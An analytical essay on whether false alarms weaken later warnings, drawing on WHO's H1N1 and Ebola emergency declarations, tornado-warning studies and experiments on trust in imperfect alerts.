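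The Fineberg committee argued that critics should judge WHO by what it knew at the time. Doctors in Mexico had followed 899 patients admitted to hospital between late March and 1 June 2009. Of these, 58 became critically ill and about 24 of those (41%) died, which was nearly 3% of all the hospital patients. But hospital patients are the sickest, and nobody knew how many other people had caught the virus and recovered at home, so the overall death rate could not be calculated. As late as August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range turned out to be about five times too high.

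This is a good defence of what WHO did in the spring and summer of 2009, when governments had to order vaccine before anyone could be confident that the disease would stay mild for most people. It is a weaker defence of the long period at phase 6 that followed. WHO had already written on 11 May 2009 that, outside Mexico, the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people. It could not lower the phase on those grounds because the phase did not measure severity.

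### Vaccine that people did not take

The vaccine campaign is the clearest evidence that the public did not respond to the declaration as intended, but its timing makes that evidence harder to interpret. The first doses became available about five months after WHO identified the virus it wanted manufacturers to use. By the time supplies were plentiful, the main wave had passed in many places and interest had fallen.

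France ordered 94 million doses for a population of about 65 million, later cancelled more than half of them, and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. Godlee reported that France and Britain were trying to get out of their contracts by June 2010. In Switzerland, between 14% and 20% of people got the vaccine.

Some of the surplus came from a change in dosing, not from public indifference. Governments had planned for two doses per person, but trials showed that one was usually enough, which halved the number they needed. Meanwhile many people in poorer countries could get little vaccine or none. WHO eventually supplied 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, after delays over liability, regulation and transport.

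Most people in Europe made up their minds about vaccination in late 2009, months before Flynn, Cohen and Carter published their findings in June 2010, so the resulting scandal cannot have caused the low uptake. The low uptake may instead have contributed to the scandal, since much of the critics' case rested on the large stocks of unused vaccine.

### Trust before and after

Hostile headlines and parliamentary votes do not measure public trust, but one survey measured it as H1N1 emerged and again a year later. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) began as a study of attitudes to avian influenza in French-speaking Switzerland. H1N1 appeared while the researchers were collecting the first questionnaires, between March and June 2009. In total, 602 people answered both rounds.

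Survey respondents rated their trust in eight institutions on a five-point scale. Trust fell for all of them except the governments of countries where the virus had affected people. It fell most for WHO, the pharmaceutical industry and medical organisations. Even so, only medical organisations were trusted more than WHO.

The survey had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Trust also fell in the food industry and the European Union, neither of which had declared a pandemic. The first questionnaire asked about trust in managing avian influenza, while half of the second set asked about H1N1 instead, but answers did not differ between the two diseases. About a quarter of the respondents returned their first questionnaire after the outbreak began. They were slightly more trusting, which may have made the starting level look a little high, but the researchers allowed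 for this and still found a fall.

Most of the second questionnaires probably came back before the main findings were published in June 2010. But newspapers had been reporting allegations about WHO's links with drug companies since the start of that year. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that these allegations explain why trust in WHO and in the pharmaceutical industry fell together.

If they are right, the loss of trust was more than a cry-wolf effect. A better record might reassure people who think a forecaster is incompetent because the last forecast was wrong. It would do little for people who think the forecaster took a bribe, since they would doubt the next forecast even if the last one had been right. The answers about the Swiss government show both kinds of distrust. Among those asked, 67% thought it had put too much pressure on people to get vaccinated, and 44% thought it had played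 up the crisis to use up its stocks of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug.

Of those who answered, 79% thought the media had exaggerated the risk, and the media were the least trusted of the eight institutions. Readers who blamed journalists for the panic may not have blamed WHO as much, which is another reason not to treat the tone of newspaper coverage as a measure of public opinion.

The survey also stopped in 2010, so it could not show whether people who had lost trust in WHO took less notice of its next warning.

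### Ebola in 2014

A false alarm can also affect the people who issue warnings. The year of accusations may have led WHO's leaders to wait too long before declaring another emergency. Some people say this is why WHO did not declare Ebola in West Africa an emergency until 8 August 2014, more than four months after it announced the outbreak in Guinea.

The idea has some circumstantial support. Chan was still Director-General in 2014, and Fukuda was still one of her senior officials. In 2009 she had declared an emergency within two days of the laboratory finding that linked the Mexican and Californian cases. Cheng and Satter (2015) reported in *Emails*, an Associated Press story based on leaked internal messages, that in 2014 WHO's leaders resisted declaring an emergency over Ebola for two months after staff raised the possibility. According to CIDRAP's *Documents shed new light on WHO's slow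 Ebola response*, senior officials in WHO's African office asked for stronger action that June, when the outbreak was already the deadliest of Ebola on record.

But the leaked messages point to different motives. CBS News' version of the story, *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, mentions worries that a declaration could anger the countries involved, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration* also mentions mining interests. None of these concerns is about raising another false alarm. WHO denied that politics had played any part and said that people had misinterpreted the documents. Officials may still have feared for their own reputations but been too embarrassed to write it down.

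The travel and trade restrictions that countries imposed during the H1N1 emergency may have influenced WHO officials, independently of any accusation that WHO had exaggerated the threat. Throughout the emergency WHO advised countries not to close borders or restrict trade, but some did so anyway. Mexico lost flights and pork exports, although pork did not carry the infection. Of 56 countries that answered a WHO survey, six had restricted animals or goods from affected countries, and half had advised their citizens against travelling there. An official who remembered this in June 2014 had good reason to fear that declaring an Ebola emergency would hurt Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

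Chan declared polio an emergency only about a month before the arguments over Ebola, which is also hard to reconcile with a general fear at WHO of declaring emergencies. The polio decision was safer, though, because a large eradication campaign already existed and few people were likely to call the disease a false alarm.

WHO's explanation was that the spread of Ebola had no precedent and that it lacked resources and information from the field, according to Global News' *Emails*. Lack of information cannot be the whole explanation, because the leaked documents showed that WHO's leaders knew how serious the situation was. Lack of capacity is more plausible, since the Fineberg review had warned in 2011 that WHO's emergency systems suited short, local outbreaks. A WHO official told reporters in 2015, "We're not made for operations," according to Associated Press' *WHO denies politics swayed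 Ebola emergency declaration* (2015).

WHO appointed an independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, to examine the response. The panel concluded in 2015 that the delay in declaring an emergency was unjustifiable, and that WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture for a full emergency response. Weak capacity would explain a poor response on the ground better than it explains the late declaration, since declaring an emergency takes little more than a committee meeting and a decision. Deference to the affected governments is the best-documented explanation for the delay. The H1N1 backlash may have added to the reluctance, but showing this would require a message or testimony from someone involved who gave it as a reason for waiting.

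## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

The Swiss survey showed that trust in WHO fell after H1N1, but it did not show whether people paid less attention to WHO's next warning. Tornado research comes closer to answering that question. The US National Weather Service issues many tornado warnings, and about three in four are false alarms. Because that share varies from place to place, researchers can check whether people respond less where warnings have been wrong more often, but their results conflict.

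### Alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments on the cry-wolf effect in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time.

The false-alarm effect is more likely to appear in the laboratory, because the same experimenter makes the same threat and the volunteers know that the first one came to nothing. A weaker reaction to the second threat could also come from habituation, unless volunteers who received the first shock stayed afraid. Less fear also need not mean less action, since someone can walk to a shelter calmly.

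LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reviews several later experiments that measured what people did. In some, people responded more slowly when fewer of the alarms were true, and in others, drivers complied more with warning systems that gave fewer false alarms. James Bliss found that people respond to alarms roughly in proportion to how often they expect the alarms to be right. This is a poor strategy when the danger is grave and responding takes little effort, because someone who follows it with a system that is right 60% of the time will ignore four alarms in ten, including about four in ten of the real ones.

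Once people know that a warning system gives false alarms, how often it does so may matter less. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports one experiment in which participants ignored warning sounds that included false alarms, whether the sounds were fairly reliable or not. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates.

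### Tornado deaths and injuries

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the most serious evidence of a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. It compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected and injured 14% to 32% more. The comparison allowed for the tornado's strength, how common tornadoes were in the area and how much advance warning people had.

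Deaths and injuries are a good measure because they do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualties that people ignored warnings, without observing them do so, and a regression can account only for measured differences between places. If the places with the most false alarms also had some unmeasured feature that made tornadoes deadlier, the researchers would have wrongly attributed its effect to the false alarms.

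### Surveys of trust and action

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied how false alarms might change people's responses to later warnings. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared the answers with records of past warnings and tornadoes, and found that people's views of accuracy partly reflected what had happened where they lived.

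This fits the cry-wolf effect, but the cause could also run the other way, because people who already distrust the government may assume that its warnings are wrong. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people with more trust in their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, and the researchers acknowledge that each belief may affect the other.

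Trainor and colleagues asked about real warnings rather than hypothetical ones. Between 2008 and 2010, they telephoned people in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, completing 804 interviews after 17 events, all within a month of the event. Where a county's three-year false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a respondent had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

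These are large effects, but the evidence for them is weaker than you might expect from 804 interviews. Everyone interviewed after an event came from the same area, so the study had at most 17 different false alarm ratios to compare. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and women, white people and people over 65 were overrepresented. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

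Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people ignore later tornado warnings. They ran four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states, asking whether respondents had taken action after a warning about a past tornado. They also calculated each county's false alarm ratio over the five years to July 2016. Neither this ratio nor the county's number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken action.

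| Study | Evidence | Measure of response | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | Deaths and injuries | More of both |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Regional survey matched to warning records | Intended response to a hypothetical warning | Less trust, and so a weaker intended response |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 interviews after 17 events | Action reported within a month | Less action |
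| Lim and colleagues | Four online surveys in the Southeast | Action recalled from a past tornado | No detectable difference |

### Why the tornado studies disagree

Small sample size alone does not explain why Lim and colleagues did not find the effect. On a rough calculation from their estimates, a rise of ten percentage points in the false alarm rate would change the odds of taking action by between a 6% fall and a 15% rise. The same calculation for Trainor and colleagues gives a fall of between 7% and 28%, so the two ranges do not quite overlap. However, both calculations treat neighbours in one county as separate evidence about the county's record. With only 17 events, the true range for Trainor and colleagues must be wider, so chance could still explain part of the disagreement.

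Memory is another likely reason. Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm in the past few weeks, while respondents in the online surveys could be describing one from years before. Some of the false alarms in the county's record may even have come after the tornado the respondent described.

The false alarm ratios of the southeastern counties also had little room to vary. They averaged 87% or 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. The average county had about 13 warnings in that time, of which 11 would be false at a ratio of 87% and all 13 at 100%. A resident of the county with the lower ratio would have to notice two extra tornadoes somewhere in the county over five years to know that its record was better.

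Most people do not know how often warnings in their area are false. In the telephone survey, 65% rated the frequency of local false alarms at one or two on a scale of ten, although in most of the areas more than half of warnings were false. Respondents in the Southeast estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false, less than half the real share, and their estimates did not correlate with their own county's ratio. The Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning was false. Its definition of a false alarm also differs from a household's experience, because a warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, even if most people there see only rain.

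This makes it harder to explain why Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false alarm ratio predicted what people did, but people's own estimates of it did not. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate the ratio accurately, for example by seeing their neighbours stay outside when the siren sounds. Or the counties may have differed in some other way that affected both the warnings and the response, which would also cast doubt on the casualty figures.

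Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action. This may be due to the wording of the question, because respondents were asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings was false. Someone who follows every warning closely will remember more false ones and may also be quicker to take shelter. In the same surveys, people who thought false alarms were common were no more likely to call the alerts inaccurate.

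People's predictions about their own behavior are inconclusive. Of the southeastern respondents, 58% expected a false alarm to make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% expected to be more critical of future warnings and 38% expected to second-guess them. Many evidently expected both positive and negative effects. They also reported much more relief and gratitude, but no more anger, when a warning proved false.

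In the southeastern surveys, people who did nothing more often said that they had seen no danger than that they had disbelieved the alert. 1,341 people said they had not thought the storm was a threat, 868 said a previous experience indicated they were not in danger, and 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. Those previous experiences may have included false alarms, so the figure of 459 could understate the cry-wolf effect. But *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* points out that researchers have seldom checked whether people who fail to take shelter are complacent. Someone who stays put because the radar shows the storm passing to the north, for example, has paid attention to the warning.

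False alarms probably do more damage when people can easily count them. Carnation, a small town in Washington state, has had repeated false alarms from a dam failure warning system. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, but nobody came, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One resident said, "I just don't trust it anymore," and would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. This is an anecdote from one town, but Carnation's situation is closer to Breznitz's laboratory experiments than a tornado warning is, because everyone heard the same alarm and knew that the dam had held.

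### Stating the probability

If people distrust warnings because so many are wrong, an authority can issue fewer warnings or say how likely the danger is. LeClerc and Joslyn compared the two approaches in an experiment (*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, 2015). LeClerc's dissertation describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail, with 354 students in the analysis.

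Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, the student saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spend $1,000 of virtual money on salt. If the road froze without salt, the company paid a $5,000 penalty, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer advised most of the students when to salt. It advised some groups to salt once the chance of freezing reached 10%, and others only once it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of these groups also saw the probability of freezing.

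LeClerc scored compliance by comparing students' decisions with those of a group that received no advice. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

| Chance of a freeze at which the computer advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights without advice to salt | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 of 18 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
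| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 of 18 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 of 18 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 of 18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Keeping the threshold at 20% and stating the probability improved compliance and decisions. The average expected cost of a night fell from $1,050 to $991, compared with the $920 that perfect use of the information would have achieved.

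Stating the probability had less effect on trust. Across all the groups that received advice, it raised the average rating from 2.49 to 2.74 on a six-point scale, but only from 2.29 to 2.38 where false alarms were most common. A stated probability seems to help people use an imperfect warning, but to do little to restore their trust in one that is nearly always in effect.

The experiment tested a narrow range of false alarm ratios, from 53% to 68%. The students made 60 decisions in one sitting and learned the result of each, whereas a county in the Southeast gets two or three tornado warnings a year. In an earlier version of the task, students abandoned the computer's advice after an average of only three nights. People may give up on a real warning system much more slowly, because they get less evidence about it.

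Probabilities can also discourage people from acting when they should. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile at a 17% chance of freezing. Between about 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. A low number can reassure people even when the possible loss is large. LeClerc suggested comparing the danger with its usual level instead, for example by describing a 17% chance of extreme cold as odds six times higher than on a typical winter night. He also noted that such comparisons made people too cautious in research on medical risks.

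### The cost of staying silent

Raising the threshold for warnings has a drawback, because missed events damage trust too. Ripberger and colleagues found that tornadoes without a warning, like false alarms, lowered trust in the Weather Service and weakened people's intended response to future warnings. In the road experiment, the group with the fewest false alarms received no advice to salt on 11 of the 18 freezing nights. These students' average trust rating was low, at 2.76 out of six, but about as high as any other group's. Even so, the advice made no difference on average to what they did.

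With volcanoes, failing to warn people can be much worse than a false alarm. In 1976 the authorities evacuated people around La Soufrière on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, but the large eruption they feared didn't happen. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later assessments judged the evacuation justified, although French scientists argued bitterly about it at the time. Failures to warn people before the eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism. The Nevado del Ruiz eruption killed more than 20,000 people. These are a few famous cases, though, and disasters are easier to remember than unnecessary evacuations.

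US tornado forecasters have already moved towards issuing fewer warnings. Since about 2012, a smaller share of their warnings have been false alarms, but they have also missed more tornadoes and given people less time to take cover. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons saw merit in the change because tornadoes were deadlier where false alarms had been common. But his study with Sutter estimated that the harm from extra false alarms and the benefit of earlier warnings were about equal, so it does not clearly favour the change. Lim and colleagues instead advise forecasters to issue a warning when they are unsure.

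How readily an authority should issue warnings depends on the harm a missed event would do and on the size of the cry-wolf effect. Suppose that one more false alarm makes 1% of people ignore the next real warning, while a missed event leaves everyone without one. The authority could then issue many extra false alarms for each event it caught and still protect more people. But if the effect is as strong as it seems to be in Carnation, a few false alarms could make everyone ignore a working siren.

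### When prevention works

Some warnings look like false alarms because the response to them prevented the harm. A manager who salts the road cannot tell from the lack of accidents whether the road would have frozen, because a salted road is safe either way. The students in the experiment could check the temperature afterwards, but governments that respond to a warning of an epidemic or a terrorist attack often cannot find out whether the warning was correct.

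This is the near-miss problem. In tornado research, a near miss usually means the danger came close, as when a storm changes direction and spares a town. The problem is worse when the response prevents the event. Suppose an authority issues 100 warnings and the danger is real in 50 cases. If the response prevents 40 of those 50 events, the public sees only ten, and the false alarm ratio appears to be 90% even though only half of the warnings were mistaken.

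People who judge the authority by this record may then respond less. If their response prevented only 20 events, 30 would happen, and the apparent false alarm ratio would fall to 70%. The warnings would look more accurate because people were responding less. A low false alarm ratio is therefore a bad target for an authority whose warnings are meant to prevent the events they warn about.

When no harm follows a warning, an authority that claims success needs evidence that the danger existed, such as a temperature reading, a virus in sewage or the explosives from a foiled plot. The absence of harm is not enough, because it also follows a false alarm. The authority can also compare places that acted on the warning with similar places that did not. Without either kind of evidence, neither the authority nor its critics can know whether a particular warning was false.

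### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises authorities to tell the public why false alarms and near misses happen. Such explanations are needed because people understand false alarms differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted. But 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few thought that forecasters had lied to them.

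The evidence that explanation repairs trust is mostly indirect. LeClerc cites research on driver warnings in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. He also cites surveys in which most hurricane evacuees said they would leave again, even though their evacuation had proved unnecessary. This suggests that many people excuse a false alarm without any official explanation. People who thought of false alarms as reasonable mistakes tended to think they were rarer, but Trainor and colleagues found no sign that how people defined a false alarm affected whether they took protective action.

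None of the tornado studies compared people who received an explanation after a false alarm with people who did not. A forecasting office could test this by sending a short explanation to half of the phones in a warned area after a false alarm, then comparing how the two halves respond to the next warning. For now, there is better evidence for stating the probability beforehand than for explaining afterwards.

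The value of an explanation must also depend on what it says. People have a reason to respond next time if they are told that the storm weakened ten minutes before it reached them. But if the honest explanation is that the equipment failed again, as may happen with a dam siren, residents have good reason to keep doubting it until someone repairs it.

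## Whether one WHO declaration weakens the next

WHO had declared nine emergencies by 2026. If declarations lose force with use, the ninth should have influenced governments, donors and the public less than the first. Nobody can say whether it did, because nobody has established how much any declaration influences them. When commenting on whether the COVID-19 emergency should end, Clare Wenham, who studies global health policy at the London School of Economics (LSE), said there was no "robust evidence base" on what effect a declaration has, and that researchers had been seeking money to study it for years. An LSE project with Wenham as its contact examines whether a declaration triggers a response within countries, whether it releases emergency funds, and whether rich and poor countries react differently.

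### What a test would need

WHO tends to declare emergencies when outbreaks are getting worse. Searches, headlines and donations would probably rise in those weeks anyway, so a rise after a declaration doesn't show that the declaration caused it. To estimate the declaration's effect, a researcher would need data from before it, and a comparison outbreak that was about as severe and growing about as fast but had no declaration.

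Suppose that news stories about an outbreak rise from 100 a week to 250 after a declaration, while stories about a similar undeclared outbreak rise from 100 to 180. The declaration then accounts for 70 of the 150 extra stories. To detect fatigue, a researcher would have to repeat this comparison for each declaration and see whether the effect shrinks. A fall in total coverage from one emergency to the next would not by itself show fatigue, because the later disease might be milder, less novel or further from the world's main newsrooms. These differences are very hard to allow for with only nine declarations, covering six diseases.

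Good comparison cases are rare. In May 2026, severe outbreaks of Ebola in Congo and hantavirus on a cruise ship emerged at the same time. Both affected several countries and had similar early fatality rates, but WHO declared an emergency only for Ebola. However, Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) point out in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* that the two viruses spread differently. The features that lead WHO to declare an emergency may also attract more attention from journalists and donors.

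There was also almost no time to take a measurement before the 2026 Ebola declaration. The outbreak became official on 15 May. Tedros declared the emergency on 17 May, two days before the Emergency Committee first met, according to allAfrica's *Emergency Committee Recommendations Regarding the Epidemic of Ebola Virus* (2026). The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) declared a continental emergency on 18 May. Monthly or even weekly figures cannot separate the effects of three announcements in four days.

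### Searches after successive declarations

The longest comparison is *Public Information Demand During the 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* (Öztürk and Aylı, 2026), which tracked worldwide Google searches for "Ebola" through six outbreaks. Google publishes relative figures instead of counts, with the busiest month, October 2014, set at 100. The table shows the five outbreaks for which the paper discusses a peak.

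| Outbreak | PHEIC | Cases | Peak search interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa, 2014–16 | Yes | Over 28,600 | 100 |
| Eastern Congo (Kivu), 2018–20 | From July 2019 | 3,481 | 5 |
| Uganda, 2022 | No | 164 | 1 or less |
| Kasai, Congo, 2025 | No | 64 | 1 or less |
| Congo and Uganda, 2026 | Yes | Over 3,300 by July | 6 |

Öztürk and Aylı think the drop after 2014 is consistent with compassion fatigue, but they list several other explanations without choosing between them. Declaration fatigue fits the figures poorly. The lowest peaks in interest came during two outbreaks for which WHO declared no emergency, and which were also very small. The 2014 peak came two months after WHO declared that emergency, so later events, such as the spread of Ebola in the United States, probably contributed more to it than the declaration did. Interest then fell almost to its usual level within a year, while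 the virus was still spreading and the emergency was still in force.

The fairest comparison in the table is between the Kivu and 2026 outbreaks. By July 2026 the new outbreak had nearly as many cases as Kivu had in total. Its search peak was one point higher, so search interest was no lower around the ninth declaration than around the fifth. But that difference may be due to rounding, and the newer outbreak was growing much faster.

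Average interest was also higher in 2026, at 3.3 compared with 1.0 for Kivu, but the averages are not comparable because the 2026 figure covers only the start of the outbreak, when interest is usually strongest. The paper gives the periods as three weeks and 23 weeks, but it probably means months, since it used monthly data and the Kivu outbreak lasted almost two years. The searches were also mostly in English, so they are a poor measure of interest in Congo, where public life is mainly in French and many people are offline.

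*Trends in Online Search Activity and the Correlation with Daily New Cases* reports that worldwide searches for mpox were stable before the 2022 mpox declaration, WHO's seventh, and rose by 43% after it. A scoping review, *Characteristics, Influence, Prevention, and Control Measures of the Mpox Infodemic*, reports that interest peaked twice that summer, once at the declaration and once when WHO said that mpox could spread through sex. This evidence includes a measure of interest from before the declaration, but no comparison outbreak. The review also cites research in which interest jumped after the first human case in a country and soon faded.

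An alarm about one disease can increase interest in others. *Reddit and Google Activity Related to Non-COVID Epidemic Diseases Surged* found that searches for six earlier epidemic diseases rose after the first reports of COVID-19. For Ebola, H1N1, MERS and SARS, the increase lasted at least until the end of 2020. People frightened by a new virus may have wanted to compare it with older ones, so this does not show that they would have heeded another Ebola warning. But if each alarm reduced the public's interest in epidemics, we would expect these searches to have fallen.

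### Research, money and travel bans

It is unclear whether scientists responded less to the Kivu declaration than to earlier ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies*, found that the number of papers rose sharply after the H1N1, West African Ebola and Zika outbreaks, but not noticeably after WHO declared the Kivu Ebola emergency in July 2019. However, their data end less than six months after that declaration, and papers on the earlier outbreaks took up to two years to peak. One passage also misdates the declaration to 2018, although a table gives the correct date. SARS produced a similar surge in 2003 and 2004, before PHEICs existed, so scientists may respond to outbreaks whether or not WHO declares an emergency.

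Funding has not fallen steadily from one declaration to the next. *Follow the money* (Robertson, Graeden and colleagues, 2024) traced more than $76 billion in international funding for the response to the first seven emergencies. The first, H1N1, received $23 million, and the sixth, COVID-19, received over $65 billion. The gap mostly reflects how severe COVID-19 was. The H1N1 figure is also misleadingly low because the analysis excludes governments' domestic spending and in-kind donations such as vaccines. The study did not test whether funding changed when WHO made each declaration.

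Governments sometimes respond to a declaration by doing what WHO has asked them not to do. According to Catherine Worsnop, close to a quarter of states imposed travel or trade barriers against WHO's advice during both the H1N1 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Using data from the Ebola outbreak, she argues that the declaration itself provoked some of these barriers. If so, the Ebola declaration, WHO's third, still had a considerable effect on governments, though not the one WHO wanted. Orlando Advocate's *Ebola treatment capacity expands in DR Congo as WHO issues new guidelines* reported that Tedros was again criticising broad travel restrictions in June 2026, this time over the new Ebola outbreak.

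COVID-19 is the hardest case for the view that a PHEIC makes governments act. *What is a public health emergency?* (Ravelo, 2022) reports that reviews of the response found that most countries did not take robust action after the January 2020 declaration until March, when WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. Chatham House's *Coronavirus* (2020) notes that people had begun asking WHO why it had not declared a pandemic, although the word had no widely accepted definition. WHO had already issued the strongest alert the Regulations then allowed.

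Fatigue probably doesn't explain the public's indifference, since many people had never heard the term PHEIC. Health ministries did know the term, but the virus had spread much further by March, so their later response may have had little to do with WHO's choice of words.

### How committees have applied the criteria

A declaration can also lose force if nobody can tell how serious an outbreak must be for WHO to declare an emergency. If WHO's threshold changes from one event to the next, people learn less from each declaration about how serious the event is, even if declarations are rare.

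Two studies have examined the committees' published reasons. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) covered 66 statements on nine events and recorded which of the three criteria each committee cited. It found that committees interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently, and often failed to explain which ones an event had met. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in 101 statements from April 2009 to November 2023.

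Some of Hemmat and colleagues' examples are stronger than others. In 2009 the committee did not describe H1N1 as extraordinary when the emergency began, but WHO ended the emergency on the grounds that the event was no longer extraordinary. The first statement was only 217 words long, so the decision may have been sound but badly explained. They also contrast MERS with COVID-19. The MERS committee advised against a declaration partly because it had not seen established spread between people. On 23 January 2020 the COVID-19 committee knew that the virus was spreading between people, but WHO did not declare an emergency for another week. These decisions are compatible if spread between people is necessary for a declaration but not sufficient.

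The committees have since become more open. Their statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the 2022 mpox committee was the first to work through all three criteria in detail. If inconsistent reasoning was weakening declarations, it should have weakened recent ones less. But both studies analysed only what the committees published, not how governments or the public responded.

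Governments may also discount declarations they consider unfair. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, told Ravelo that African countries had good reason to complain of a double standard, because mpox had caused outbreaks there for years without the urgency that followed its spread to rich countries. Africa CDC now has its own alert, the Public Health Emergency of Continental Security, which *From PHEIC to PHECs* calls a pivotal development for the continent. It may reflect dissatisfaction with WHO's process, but African officials still take WHO's alerts seriously. In 2026 Africa CDC declared its Ebola emergency the day after WHO did.

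### Holding back over Kivu

If declarations do lose force with use, WHO could preserve their force by making fewer. In information theory, a declaration carries one bit of information if WHO declares an emergency for half of the events it reviews, and 3.3 bits if it does so for one in ten. But making fewer declarations also means not declaring an emergency for some serious outbreaks.

The committee on the Kivu Ebola outbreak advised against a declaration at three meetings in nine months. In October 2018 it said that WHO should not declare an emergency "at this time". In April 2019 it saw "no added benefit" in declaring one. In June it accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and that cases in Uganda amounted to international spread, but doubted that formal temporary recommendations would improve the response. Neither the April reason nor the June one was among the three criteria for declaring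 an emergency.

The April 2019 wording also changed what a refusal meant. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the statements for 13 earlier refusals said that the event did not meet the conditions for a PHEIC. After that, a minister who read that WHO had not declared an emergency could not tell whether the outbreak was less serious or the committee just thought a declaration would not help.

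Tedros said the response did not lack money, and he feared that a declaration would harm Congo's trade and travel, according to Duck of Minerva's *pull the alarm the coronavirus as a global emergency* (2020). Worsnop's findings suggest his fear was reasonable. There is no sign that the committee was deliberately saving the label for something worse, but the effect was still to ration declarations.

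In July 2019 the committee changed its advice. It cited the first case in Goma, but members also hoped a declaration would lead the world "to take notice and redouble our efforts". This implies that attention had been lacking while the committee was advising against a declaration. If a declaration could win attention in July, it might well have done so in April, when the committee saw no benefit in one.

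The harm done by the delay is hard to judge. The outbreak killed 2,299 people before it was contained, but Duck of Minerva saw no clear effect of the July declaration on funding or attention. If that is right, an earlier declaration might have achieved little too. Critics who blame the delay for deaths have to assume that declarations work, which Wenham says nobody has shown. The three refusals may also have made the eventual declaration less effective by persuading donors that the outbreak was not very serious. If so, anyone who saw only the weak response could mistake the harm done by rationing declarations for fatigue.

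### The ninth declaration

WHO did not hold back in 2026, but the outbreak grew far larger than the Kivu outbreak. In August the committee called the outbreak's continuing growth in Congo a matter of "grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). At the pace reported in mid-November, total cases would reach about 12,000 by the end of the month. Daily Sabah reported that cases and deaths had risen about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic.

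The poor results do not show that people ignored the declaration. Öztürk and Aylı report that search interest rose more steeply at the start than in any other Ebola outbreak since 2014, and suggest that the declaration, the unfamiliar virus and the lack of a vaccine may all have contributed. Donors evidently noticed the emergency, because they pledged about $2.9 billion, but they had paid less than half of it by November. Some may have lost interest after pledging. Others may have been waiting for contracts and approvals, or may have had less to spend than they expected.

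Aid cuts and declaration fatigue would both leave the Ebola response short of money, as with polio. One way to distinguish them would be to compare Ebola's share of donors' health budgets in 2014, 2019 and 2026, adjusted for the size of each outbreak.

Conflict explains some of the local response's failures better than fatigue does. Attacks on health workers and vehicles have disrupted the search for cases, and about two-thirds of confirmed deaths have occurred outside treatment centres. When WHO updated its recommendations in late November, it called for better security as well as faster research.

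The same declaration covered Uganda and Congo, but Uganda detected no new cases between 16 July and the August committee meeting, while the epidemic in Congo kept growing. Uganda had a much easier task, with only two confirmed cases by 22 May and no known spread from them. Still, the number of emergencies WHO had declared before cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for both countries.

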